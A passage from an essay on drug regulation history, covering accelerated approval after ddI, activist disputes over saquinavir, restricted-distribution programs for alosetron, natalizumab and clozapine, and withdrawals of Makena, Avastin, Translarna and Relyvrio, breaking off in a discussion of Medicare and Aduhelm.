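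Bristol-Myers applied for approval of ddI in April 1991 with phase 1 results from 170 adults and 98 children. The FDA then took what Kessler called a "highly unorthodox peek" at a larger trial that was still running. In that trial, patients who had taken AZT for a long time either stayed on it or switched to ddI, and researchers counted their CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The count kept falling in patients who stayed on AZT and rose by about 15 cells per cubic millimetre of blood in those who switched, a small rise, since healthy people usually have more than 800.

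The FDA approved ddI in October 1991 based on this surrogate endpoint and warned the company that the agency would withdraw the drug if the trial showed no real benefit. By April 1992 the trial had confirmed a modest benefit, and its results also allowed the FDA to recommend a lower, safer dose.

### The 1992 rule

In December 1992 the FDA turned the ddI arrangement into a general procedure through *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatment. Well-controlled trials must show that it changes a surrogate endpoint, and the change must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must also run a confirmatory trial, which the FDA expected would "usually" be under way at approval.

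The rule also created a faster withdrawal procedure, though the company would still be entitled to a hearing. The FDA could use it if the confirmatory trial failed, the company did not pursue the trial with due diligence, the drug's promotion was misleading, or other evidence showed that the drug was unsafe or ineffective. For drugs sold under restrictions, the FDA could also use it if the company broke the restrictions or they failed to keep patients safe.

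By then the FDA had a series of routes to a new drug, each requiring more evidence than the one before:

| Route | Evidence required | Who could get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel track | Promising early data | People with HIV who had no suitable treatment or trial |
| Treatment use | Evidence that it "may be effective" | Seriously ill patients with no satisfactory alternative |
| Accelerated approval | Effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | Patients with a prescription |
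| Traditional approval | Substantial evidence of effectiveness | Patients with a prescription |

One critic of the draft rule objected that it allowed "belief rather than evidence" to support a finding that a drug worked. The FDA answered that the legal standard had not changed. The statute requires proof of an effect but doesn't specify which effect, and the agency had long approved blood-pressure drugs without waiting for evidence that they prevented strokes. But the FDA acknowledged that clinical trials had already linked blood pressure to patients' health. The evidence for CD4 counts was much weaker. Surrogate measures had also misled doctors badly before. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack seemed certain to save lives, until a trial found that patients taking them were more likely to die.

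### Concorde and ddC

A few months after the rule took effect, the Concorde trial cast doubt on using CD4 counts to judge whether a drug worked. Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France had given more than 1,700 people who had HIV but no symptoms either AZT at once or a placebo until their disease progressed. After about three years, those who started AZT at once had higher CD4 counts, but they were no less likely to have developed AIDS or died. An American trial had earlier found that AZT delayed AIDS in such patients over about one year. Both results could be right if the drug's effect wore off.

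Concorde was one of several disappointing trials. According to an account in Harrington's collection, the statistician Thomas Fleming analysed 16 trials of AZT and related drugs and found that a rise in CD4 cells went with longer survival in only two.

Roche's drug ddC exposed a different weakness. Harrington was the patient representative on the advisory committee that considered it in April 1992. He saw no evidence that ddC was safe and effective, but he voted to approve it for use with AZT because most of the activists he had consulted wanted it. Roche promised follow-up studies but, Harrington later wrote, never carried them out. In 1993 a publicly funded trial found no advantage in adding ddC for patients who had already taken AZT, but the drug stayed on the market.

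### The fight over saquinavir

Harrington and other ACT UP members had by then formed the Treatment Action Group (TAG). In 1994 they learned that Roche wanted accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. The main evidence was a 24-week trial in which 99 patients took the proposed combination.

Treatment Action Group (TAG) and three other AIDS organisations asked Kessler not to invite the application for saquinavir yet. Their *Letter to David Kessler* (1994) argued that approval would set a low standard for all protease inhibitors. It also argued that researchers would feel obliged to compare later protease inhibitors with saquinavir, although nobody knew whether saquinavir helped patients.

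The letter proposed a large, simple trial instead. Participants would take one of two doses of saquinavir or a placebo, along with any other approved HIV drugs they chose. People with very low CD4 counts, or whose standard treatment had failed, could get saquinavir outside the trial. TAG estimated that the trial would need 18,000 participants.

It asked for so many because modest benefits are hard to detect. Suppose one patient in ten dies during a trial. Researchers need about 430 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that halves the deaths, and about 3,200 to have the same chance of detecting one that prevents a fifth of them. Peter Staley, a founder of TAG, argued in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that most earlier trials could have detected only very large benefits.

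Many activists were furious. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a treatment group in San Francisco, gathered support for keeping accelerated approval as it was. An anonymous flyer called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite", according to POZ's *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War*. Jeff Getty of ACT UP's Golden Gate chapter said he had expected to have a protease inhibitor in his medicine cabinet by November, but Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported that the proposed study would last two to five years. TAG's plan provided for the sickest patients, but people who were less ill would have had only a chance of getting the drug.

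Staley replied that early approval mainly helped patients like himself, who had private doctors and read treatment newsletters. Doctors in public clinics seldom prescribed drugs of unproven benefit, so their patients needed the trial results more. Kessler's figures on another HIV drug, d4T, give this some support, since 85 per cent of the people who received it before approval were white. Some organised patients were therefore speaking for unorganised ones, and they became very unpopular with the other organised patients.

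According to Staley, the FDA had already told Roche that it was too early to apply, so the letter may not have delayed saquinavir. But the campaign changed the trials. Roche doubled one of its main studies to 3,000 patients before the FDA granted accelerated approval in late 1995. Abbott used a TAG design to test its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, and found that the drug halved the risk of death over six months in patients with advanced AIDS. A trial that counted deaths could therefore be quick if the drug was strong and the patients were very ill.

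Harrington thought that approval in 1994 would have harmed thousands of people by breeding virus resistant to the better drugs of 1996. He was defending his own side, but Roche later released a much more potent version, which suggests he was right that the original dose was weak.

### Whether the FDA's concessions were erosion

Young's 1988 import policy was erosion because he relaxed enforcement without any new evidence about the drugs. The approval of ddI was not erosion, because the FDA had new data, made the approval conditional, and obtained the confirming result within months. The evidence for approving ddC was weak, but the erosion came afterwards, when Roche did not do the confirming studies and the FDA let the drug stay on sale.

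The argument that the old rule was too strict rests on the harm done by waiting. James calculated in 1986 that if AIDS deaths doubled every year, three quarters of all the deaths the epidemic would ever cause would occur during a two-year delay in releasing an effective drug. A standard that suits a new blood-pressure pill makes less sense for people who will die before the trial ends. But James's calculation assumes that the drug works, and AZT's quick approval showed that the FDA could already move fast when the evidence was strong. Much of the delay came from NIAID's slow trials and a shortage of good drugs, which a looser approval rule could do little to fix.

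Harrington argued that the new rule moved proof to a stage where nobody could compel it. A company must produce evidence before it can earn anything from a drug, but once the drug is approved, a failed trial could cost it sales. Patients who can get the drug by prescription also have less reason to risk a placebo. When TAG suggested fining companies that broke their promises, Kessler doubted that the FDA had the power. The agency could threaten to withdraw approval, but it was reluctant to say when it would do so. By November 2008 it had approved 90 applications based on surrogate endpoints through the new procedure. When GAO recommended that it clarify the conditions for withdrawal, it saw no need. It later struggled to withdraw several such drugs after their benefits failed to appear.

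The trial that confirmed ddI was nearly finished when the FDA approved the drug, whereas Roche had only promised its studies of ddC. This difference suggests that the FDA could remedy the problem without abandoning early approval, by requiring that a confirmatory trial be well under way first. TAG made this a condition of its support in 1994, asking also that the trial be likely to give a clear answer. The FDA had no explicit power to require that a trial be under way until Congress granted it in December 2022, as part of the changes that Al-Faruque (2024) describes in *Accelerated approval*.

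## Drugs that returned under restricted distribution

The 1992 rule also let the FDA approve a drug under restricted distribution. In 2007 Congress gave such schemes a firmer legal basis and a name, *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, or REMS. The FDA approves the rules, but the company checks who may have the drug and reports on the program. An AI developer checks users in much the same way under trusted access.

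By 2006 two drugs, alosetron and natalizumab, had returned to the American market under restricted distribution programs after their makers withdrew them because of dangerous side effects. A third drug, clozapine, was restricted from its approval in 1989 until 2025.

### Alosetron

Irritable bowel syndrome is not fatal, but severe cases can keep people at home because they cannot control their bowels. In February 2000 the FDA approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, for women whose main symptom was diarrhoea. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out in *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* that three of 832 patients on the drug in the main trials had already developed ischaemic colitis, which is bowel damage from reduced blood flow, compared with none of 700 on a placebo.

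About 275,000 people took alosetron in its first nine months. By November the FDA had reports of 49 cases of ischaemic colitis and 21 of severe constipation, which had led to ten operations and three deaths, according to *Alosetron tablets removed from market*. The FDA later told patients that it had offered the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, a restricted distribution program, but the company withdrew the drug instead.

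Patients protested by letter, email, telephone and public testimony (*Bowel drug to go back on market*), and in December 2001 the company applied to sell alosetron again. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the drug industry funded some of the patient groups, which makes it harder to tell how much of the campaign came from patients themselves.

In June 2002 the FDA allowed alosetron back on the market, but only for women with severe disease that had not responded to conventional treatment (FDA, 2002). Doctors had to enrol before prescribing it, and patients had to sign an agreement. The starting dose was half the dose used in an earlier trial. In *Alosetron*, Moynihan (2002) reported that senior members of the FDA's advisory committee expected more deaths. Public Citizen wanted the agency to supply the drug only under a research permit, as it had done for about 3,000 users of phenformin,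 a withdrawn diabetes drug.

The FDA had no new evidence that alosetron was safe when it allowed the drug back, and the injury count had risen to 84 cases of colitis and 113 of severe constipation, with two deaths in each group. Still, the drug's return is hard to call an erosion of the restrictions, because the agency had been willing to accept restricted sale in 2000 and the campaign won patients roughly the terms the company had rejected then.

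The program worked poorly at first. In May 2004 Wolfe used the manufacturer's figures to argue that the program had failed. A fifth of prescribing doctors had not enrolled, and a fifth of patients did not meet all the criteria. Only 36 per cent of patients had completed the first questionnaire in a voluntary survey. Among an estimated 9,365 patients, there were eight reports of colitis and eight of complications from constipation. Doctors had promised to report such injuries, but most of the reports came from patients.

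Wolfe calculated that colitis was being reported in 0.85 per 1,000 patients, compared with 0.31 before the withdrawal. He accepted that better reporting might explain part of the rise. But the program may also have missed many cases. In one large trial, 10 of 1,819 women on alosetron developed colitis within 24 weeks. At that rate, the program's 9,365 patients would have had about 50 cases, but only eight were reported. Lower doses, shorter treatment and missing reports could each explain part of the gap, but the program's data were not enough to tell how much each contributed.

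The manufacturer thought that too few doctors were prescribing alosetron and asked the FDA to remove "unintended barriers", a request that Wolfe called ghoulish. But the low sales did not clearly show under-use, because the FDA estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of cases of irritable bowel syndrome were severe. If the 275,000 original users were typical, fewer than 14,000 would have qualified under the new rules.

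Complaints about burden led to the next change. Pharmacists had to check each Lotronex prescription for a sticker showing that the doctor had enrolled. In July 2013 an advisory committee recommended dropping the sticker, and 13 of its 18 members wanted to replace it with electronic checks of the doctor's certification, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel votes to ease Lotronex REMS* (2013). One member preferred voluntary training. In 2016 the FDA dropped the sticker and made the training voluntary, which was closer to that member's proposal than to the majority's.

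The agency has now ended the program, this time with evidence, most of it gathered after the 2016 change. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* cites a stable number of injury reports since 2002 and surveys showing that prescribers understood the risks. It also notes that fewer patients were taking the drug, so the stable number of reports is not reassuring by itself. The better evidence is an analysis of health records for women who started alosetron between 2016 and 2020, which found colitis at about the rate given on the label. The FDA had loosened the program because of complaints, but it checked for harm before ending it.

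### Natalizumab and the TOUCH program

The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri) in November 2004 for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the protective covering of the nerves. Three months later, Biogen Idec and its partner Elan withdrew the drug because three trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). PML is a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables patients, and two of the three died.

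Natalizumab had a much larger benefit than alosetron. It cut relapses by about two thirds over two years, more than twice the effect of the other main drugs, according to BioWorld. Investigators also re-examined the patients from the earlier trials and found no additional cases of PML, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. The FDA could therefore estimate the risk at about one in 1,000, although it did not know whether the risk would increase with longer treatment.

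In March 2006 an advisory committee heard three hours of public testimony. Over 40 patients came, according to Wray in *PR View*, and most wanted the drug back. Pamela Clark, who had travelled from Salt Lake City at her own expense, told the committee that patients understood the risks of experimental drugs, "but we also understand the risks of doing nothing." The family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML, spoke against the drug's return. A doctor who had treated one of the dead patients said that nobody had clearly established that she had multiple sclerosis.

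The committee voted unanimously for natalizumab's return. It also voted 7–5 to let patients take it as their first treatment, according to PharmaTimes' *Tysabri should return to market, says FDA panel*. In June, however, the FDA approved the drug only for patients who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them, and only through a program called TOUCH.

Doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres must register with TOUCH before they handle natalizumab, and the doctor must enrol each patient. The doctor also obtains a brain scan before treatment to help tell PML apart from multiple sclerosis later.

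Patients receive the drug by infusion about once a month. Before each infusion a nurse completes a form, Biogen Idec's *TYSABRI Pre-infusion Patient Checklist*, in this order:

1. The nurse confirms, online or from a notice on file, that the patient is currently authorised. If not, there is no infusion.
2. The patient reads a guide to the drug's risks.
3. The nurse asks aloud about new problems with thinking, eyesight, balance or strength that have lasted several days. Two more questions cover illnesses and recent medicines that weaken the immune system.
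4. If the patient answers yes to any question, the nurse must call the prescribing doctor, who decides whether to go ahead. If the doctor cannot be reached, the patient goes home and rebooks.
5. The centre sends the form to the company within a day, whether or not it gave the infusion.

Doctors who prescribe natalizumab examine each patient three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that, and must renew the patient's authorisation every six months. Tyruko, Sandoz's close copy of natalizumab, has a parallel program. Under FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Document* (2023), a patient's authorisation for Tyruko lapses after 183 days unless the doctor has sent in a new form, so treatment ends if the doctor does nothing. Sandoz must also audit infusion centres and pharmacies, and it can remove those that break the rules.

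These checks can keep the drug from people with weak immune systems and help doctors catch PML early, but they cannot prevent most infections. The number of lives they have saved is also hard to estimate without a comparison group. TOUCH has more clearly been useful as a source of information. Natalizumab's patients could not get an infusion without the paperwork, whereas alosetron's patients could ignore the survey and keep taking the drug. Russell Katz, who ran the FDA's neurology division, said "complete" follow-up had made it possible to identify who was most at risk.

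The first two risk factors identified were more than two years of treatment and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. The third was a positive test for antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML. Many people carry the virus without harm. The FDA cleared a blood test for the antibodies in January 2012. By then doctors had reported 201 cases of PML among about 96,582 patients worldwide, according to the FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012). That is about one in 480, twice the risk officials had expected in 2006. For patients with all three risk factors, the FDA estimated the risk at 11 in 1,000.

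Researchers later found that the amount of antibody mattered too. EMA (2016) published these estimates of PML cases per 1,000 patients with antibodies:

| Length of treatment | Low antibody level | Medium level | High level | Any level, with earlier immune-suppressing drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 months | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 25–36 months | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 49–60 months | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
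| 61–72 months | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

Patients without antibodies had a risk of 0.1 per 1,000, a hundredth of the risk for those with high antibody levels in their sixth year of treatment. Patients who test negative still need regular retesting, because they can catch the virus later and the test sometimes misses it. The one-in-1,000 figure that patients debated in 2006 was far too high for some and far too low for others. With the test, a doctor can keep a low-risk patient on natalizumab for years and consider another drug for a high-risk one.

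TOUCH is still in force after 20 years. The FDA simplified the program's forms in 2023. In July 2026, it changed the reporting date for Tyruko's program so that companies could count PML cases accurately across all versions of the drug. Patients may have tolerated the checks partly because they have to visit a clinic for the infusion anyway.

### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control, and doctors also use it for patients at risk of repeated suicidal behaviour. It can cause severe neutropenia, a sometimes fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Patients therefore had blood tests every week at first, then every two weeks, then every month. Pharmacists could not dispense the drug until the doctor had reported the result.

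Wolfe, who wanted alosetron off the market, supported this program because clozapine was effective enough to justify it. But the program was demanding for people with a severe mental illness. If a patient missed a test or a doctor failed to send in the result, the pharmacy had to withhold the drug. Anyone who misses two or more days of clozapine has to restart on a low dose and build up, so a short paperwork delay could interrupt treatment for much longer.

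The number of patients who went without clozapine because of the program is uncertain. Patients and carers told the FDA that the program sometimes blocked access. Doctors have other reasons to avoid the drug, which can cause seizures and serious heart problems, so ending the program may increase clozapine use less than campaigners hope.

The way the clozapine program was run weakened it well before the FDA ended it. Each manufacturer kept its own registry until 2015, when the FDA approved a single program for all of them. Within two months, the agency had to extend the deadlines for doctors and pharmacies to register. In September 2023, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), it was still choosing not to enforce parts of the program while it began a full review. This was erosion, because the FDA was already declining to enforce those parts before the new evidence appeared. The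 agency argued that strict enforcement could have cut patients off from a drug they needed.

For the review, the FDA examined published research and reports of side effects. It also worked on new studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital and the veterans' health service, and used its own system for analysing health records. Together the studies covered 20 years. In November 2024 its advisers agreed that doctors should continue the blood tests but no longer saw a need for compulsory reporting or training. On February 24, 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the program, which formally ended that June.

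Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) credited the decision to "a long and determined advocacy effort". Complaints helped to start the review, but the FDA also had substantial new evidence. Doctors understood clozapine's risk better than they had in 1989, so the agency judged that a warning and recommended tests would be enough. The evidence did not show that the drug had become safer. FDA (2025) explained that the danger is still greatest in the first months of treatment and never disappears.

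A weakness in this argument is that doctors learned these habits while the program required them to test. The FDA set out to measure how often doctors monitored patients' blood, but its announcement doesn't include a figure. We don't yet know whether doctors will test as reliably now that pharmacists no longer check.

### Evasion, competition and weak evaluation

Natalizumab's restrictions were easier to enforce than alosetron's because Biogen could control where patients received the drug. An FDA reviewer expected about 2,000 infusion centres to take part, and the nurse who gives the drug also does the check. Alosetron is a pill, and its program depended on a pharmacist noticing a missing sticker. Even so, the reviewer wanted Biogen to assign each vial of natalizumab to a named patient, to make unapproved use harder.

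Safety programs can also delay cheaper competitors. By law, a generic manufacturer normally had to share one program with the original company, which has little reason to hurry the negotiations. *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS program* (Conner, 2015) gives the FDA's grounds for letting a generic version of alosetron use a separate program. Tyruko was approved in August 2023 but went on sale only in November 2025, after a wait for approval of its own antibody test (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025).

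Companies often judge these programs by asking doctors and patients what they know, which is easier than finding out whether the rules prevent injuries. Randomised tests are rare, but one examined the agreement form that patients must sign before taking the abortion drug mifepristone. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports that patients who answered questions before reading the form knew as much as those who had already signed it. Patients therefore seem to have learned little from the form, though the trial did not test the program's other rules.

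The FDA is still loosening such programs to reduce their burden. In November 2026 it ordered changes to the programs for thalidomide, now a treatment for a blood cancer, and two related drugs. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that some patients may now take their pregnancy tests at home and that the programs will drop certain patient surveys. The testing change matters more because an undetected pregnancy could expose a fetus to the drug, while the surveys only record what patients know or remember.

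## Withdrawing a drug that patients already take

Restricted distribution lets some patients keep a dangerous drug, but when trials fail to show that a drug works, the regulator may have to take it away from everyone, including people who are sure it is helping them. The FDA had to order Makena off the market and remove breast cancer from the approved uses of Avastin. The European Commission declined to renew a temporary permission for Translarna. The maker of Relyvrio withdrew the drug voluntarily, as it had promised. Aduhelm kept its approval, but Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans over 65, refused to pay for it outside clinical trials.

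### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011, after a trial of 463 women in which those on the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial could not show whether the drug made babies healthier, so the FDA required a second trial, called PROLONG.

American doctors already treated the injection as standard care, and many did not want to risk assigning a patient to a placebo. Only 23 per cent of the women in PROLONG were American. The results came three years late. AMAG, which had bought Makena in 2014, brought in more than $1 billion from the drug while the trial was running, according to RAPS.

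AMAG announced the results in March 2019. PROLONG had compared Makena with a placebo in 1,708 women in nine countries, with the results that Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, reports:

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Death or serious illness of the newborn | 5.4% | 5.2% |

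None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance, and two of the three slightly favoured the placebo.

Getting Makena off the market took another 49 months. An advisory committee voted 9–7 for withdrawal later in 2019, but the FDA's drug reviewers did not formally propose it until October 2020, 19 months after the results. The company asked for a hearing. The agency took ten months to grant one and another 14 to hold it. It decided within six months of the hearing.

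Covis, which had bought AMAG by then, accepted at the hearing that PROLONG had not confirmed any benefit to babies. The advisory committee agreed 15–0, according to *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). The committee also voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena reduced preterm births, and 14–1 against leaving the drug on sale while Covis ran another trial.

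Covis argued that the women in PROLONG were the wrong ones to study, because they were at lower risk than those in the first trial and most lived outside the United States. It pointed to 87 participants at especially high risk, in whom the drug seemed to help, though it called its own analysis "hypothesis generating". But if researchers test 20 separate groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a useless drug has about a 64 per cent chance of seeming to work in at least one of them. The FDA's reviewers found no benefit in any of the groups that the investigators had chosen in advance.

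Covis could make this argument partly because Makena was already popular. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, had started in November 2009, more than a year before the approval, but to avoid this problem it would also have needed to enrol most of its American participants before their doctors could prescribe the drug outside the trial.

Preterm birth is more common among Black women, and some of Makena's defenders argued that withdrawal would leave them without a treatment. Milena Berhane of the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance told the hearing that evidence from American women of colour should count for more than a failed trial in mostly white European women. That objection is reasonable when a trial's participants differ from the patients who will take the drug, but neither trial showed that the drug's effect depended on race. Later research also gives the argument little support. *Progesterone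 therapy for prevention of recurrent spontaneous preterm birth* cites a study of more than 800 women, mostly Black women and high-risk white women, in which treatment did not make a pregnancy more likely to reach 35 weeks.

Covis also said that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. One committee member agreed, because women might be wary of a drug that the FDA had withdrawn. The patient representative expected the opposite. If she were asked to join a randomised trial while Makena was still on sale, she said, "I would find a way to get it." Most of the committee shared her view.

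In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw Makena but asked for time to let current patients finish their 21-week courses. According to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, the FDA's reviewers preferred a formal order, which would also remove the generic versions. In April the agency ended the approval immediately. Nobody had shown that the drug worked, so a woman who stopped halfway through lost no demonstrated benefit. The FDA acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation.

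The PROLONG trial had persuaded many doctors, and use of the treatment had fallen by 45 per cent before the FDA issued any order. But the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had continued to back Makena. Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) quotes the college's 2020 argument that the need was great and no other option was available. Citeline's *Makena* reports that the college and the main society of specialists in high-risk pregnancy changed their advice only after the FDA's order.

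### Avastin and the powers Congress added

The FDA had reason to avoid such fights. In 2008 it had granted accelerated approval to Avastin (bevacizumab), an existing cancer drug, for breast cancer that had spread. Genentech, the manufacturer, completed the required research fairly promptly, but the FDA concluded that the results did not confirm a benefit. In December 2010 the agency proposed withdrawing the approval for breast cancer. Patients, families and others sent more than 400 submissions, and some patients questioned whether the FDA had any right to come between them and their doctors. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg ordered the withdrawal in November 2011. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer if someone would pay for it.

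One senior official remembered the episode as "Armageddon" in an interview with the legal scholar Matthew Herder. Another told him that acting on a study was often a bigger problem than getting a company to do it. By the time the results arrive, the official said, there is "a huge and vocal constituency for the product". *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) also reports that the FDA gave Genentech a more elaborate procedure than its rules required. The agency kept the reviewers who wanted the withdrawal apart from the commissioner who would decide, and assigned separate lawyers to each. This made the decision fairer but took a lot of work. The FDA did the same for Makena.

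After Avastin, the FDA preferred to persuade companies to withdraw drugs themselves. Early in 2022 it scheduled an advisory meeting on umbralisib, a lymphoma drug that might increase the risk of death, and the company asked to withdraw it before the committee met. A review that Herder cites found that only five of 93 accelerated approvals for cancers and blood diseases had been withdrawn in the first 25 years. Another 16 followed in about two years, when the FDA was examining these approvals more closely. Companies can evidently move faster when they expect the agency to act. Fortune (2023) described Makena as the first drug that the FDA had approved on early data and then formally forced off the market. Avastin had stayed on the market and lost only one of its uses.

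A withdrawn drug can also return to the market. Pfizer withdrew gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug, in 2010 after its confirmatory trial showed no benefit and several participants died from its toxic effects. Two later trials with different dosing found that it prolonged survival, and the FDA approved a lower-dose version in 2017. People who had believed in gemtuzumab were partly right, but keeping it on sale at the original dose would have exposed patients to more toxicity.

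Congress changed the procedure in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The Act lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and it makes companies report on the trial's progress every six months. It also replaces the full hearing with a shorter process. The company gets an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA must consult an advisory committee only if the company asks and no committee has advised on the withdrawal.

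These changes came too late for Makena. They might have saved much of the two years the agency spent granting and arranging a hearing, since a committee had already voted in 2019. But they would not have shortened the 19 months before the FDA proposed withdrawal. Daniel Aaron, a lawyer and physician whom Craven interviewed, thought the new procedure was still lengthy. He also pointed out that the Act does little to stop the FDA from accepting weak evidence in the first place.

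### Translarna's renewable permission

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that gradually destroys muscle and mostly affects boys. The drug Translarna (ataluren) is for patients who can still walk and whose disease is caused by one type of genetic fault. The European Union gave it a conditional authorisation in July 2014, while its effectiveness was still uncertain. Conditional authorisations last one year, and the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, had to apply for each renewal and do more research.

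In 2023 the EMA's scientific committee recommended against another renewal because the research had not confirmed that the drug worked. PTC asked for a re-examination, and the committee reached the same conclusion in January 2024. The Commission would normally have adopted that opinion, but in May it sent the file back to the committee.

Families had appealed to the Commission to keep the drug. The reasons EMA (2024) gave for another review were additional data from patients' ordinary treatment and a recent judgment by the EU's highest court on the impartiality of the agency's outside experts. The Commission may also have been responding to the families, but it had legitimate grounds for the review.

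The committee considered the new data, consulted experts, and again recommended against renewal in June, then confirmed that opinion in October after a second re-examination. According to MedicalBrief, it recognised how badly patients needed a treatment but found no confirmed effect even in those it had expected to respond best. It also judged that the data were now comprehensive, which undermined the case for another conditional renewal because the original permission had depended on the evidence being incomplete. The Commission decided against renewal on 28 March 2025, according to EMA's *Translarna*.

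Sending the file back therefore delayed Translarna's withdrawal by about ten months without changing the outcome. The committee used the delay to examine new evidence, so it did not clearly erode the restriction. But it shows that a time limit is weaker than it sounds, because under European rules a conditional authorisation stays valid while an application to renew it is pending. Translarna remained on sale through every re-examination, and no patient lost access because of its annual expiry date.

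The time limit still helped the regulator. PTC had to ask for permission again each year, so the committee could review all the evidence without first starting a case against the company.

Some patients could still get Translarna after its authorisation ended. According to PTC Therapeutics (2025), the Commission indicated that individual countries could allow continued use under two provisions of EU law. One lets a country supply a withdrawn medicine for a transitional period to patients who already take it, and the other lets a doctor order an unauthorised medicine for a particular patient. In Britain, which had left the EU, the drug remained available through the National Health Service, according to the charity Duchenne UK.

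A boy's access therefore depends on where he lives. National exceptions make the end of an authorisation less abrupt for families who have relied on a drug for years. They also let governments keep paying for a treatment whose benefit a decade of research has not confirmed.

### Why Relyvrio's maker kept its promise

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients die within a few years. Amylyx Pharmaceuticals applied for approval of its ALS drug Relyvrio based on a single phase 2 trial. In 2022 the FDA's advisers first opposed approval, then supported it after the company submitted new analyses, according to Inside Health Policy. During the advisers' review, Amylyx promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial, PHOENIX, failed. The FDA approved Relyvrio that September.

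The promise was important because the drug had traditional approval. If Amylyx had changed its mind, the FDA could not have used the faster withdrawal procedure for drugs with accelerated approval.

Amylyx announced on 8 March 2024 that Relyvrio had not slowed ALS in the PHOENIX trial, which followed 664 patients for 48 weeks. Alzforum's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* gives a p-value of 0.667 for the main result, meaning that if the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three. Results on the other measures, including quality of life and muscle function, were also negative. On 4 April, Amylyx said it would withdraw the drug.

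Alzforum thought the company had promised this only "sort of", so it may have left itself some room to back out. It also had a financial reason to do so, since Relyvrio had brought in $381 million in 2023, according to ChemDiv's *Amylyx axes ALS drug from market after Phase III failure*. But the company's shares fell by more than 85 per cent after the trial, which suggests that investors already expected most of those sales to disappear. The shares rose by more than 7.5 per cent on the morning Amylyx announced the withdrawal, according to Value The Markets' *ALS drug will be pulled from US market*. Amylyx laid off 70 per cent of its staff but planned to keep testing Relyvrio and another drug for other diseases. It would need the FDA's approval to sell them, so breaking a public promise to the agency would probably have hurt the company.

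Patients did not resist much either. The ALS Association (2024) recalled that patients had told the FDA they were willing to take the risk that the drug would prove ineffective. They had asked for early access knowing this, and most of them seem to have accepted the result. Amylyx also offered the drug free to current patients who wanted to continue, so those who thought it was helping them did not have to stop.

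Amylyx kept its promise, but one case is not much evidence that such promises work, and the PHOENIX results left the company very little to argue about. If the trial had narrowly missed its endpoint, or had appeared to show a benefit in one group of patients, Amylyx could have made the kind of case that Covis made for Makena.

Formally withdrawing Relyvrio took much longer than the company's decision to stop selling it. Amylyx stopped marketing the drug on 31 October 2024, and the FDA asked it that day for a letter requesting formal withdrawal. The official notice, FDA (2025), came out the following August. The delay mattered little because Amylyx was no longer selling the drug.

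### Aduhelm and the payer

Aduhelm (aducanumab) removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed not to be working, then reanalysed the data and found slower decline in one trial but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA's advisers voted against the drug.

Patient groups then held a "listening session" with the agency's leaders. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's office for new drugs, said afterwards that patients were "willing to accept some uncertainty" in return for access to a drug that might help. On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval, treating the removal of amyloid as a surrogate endpoint. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete the confirmatory trial. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug.

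Most people with Alzheimer's are over 65, so Medicare's decision determined whether they could afford the drug. Medicare applies a different legal test from the FDA's. It pays for treatment that is "reasonable and necessary" for its patients, and it can decide that an approved drug does not qualify. Officially, such decisions do not consider the cost of treatment, according to the *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

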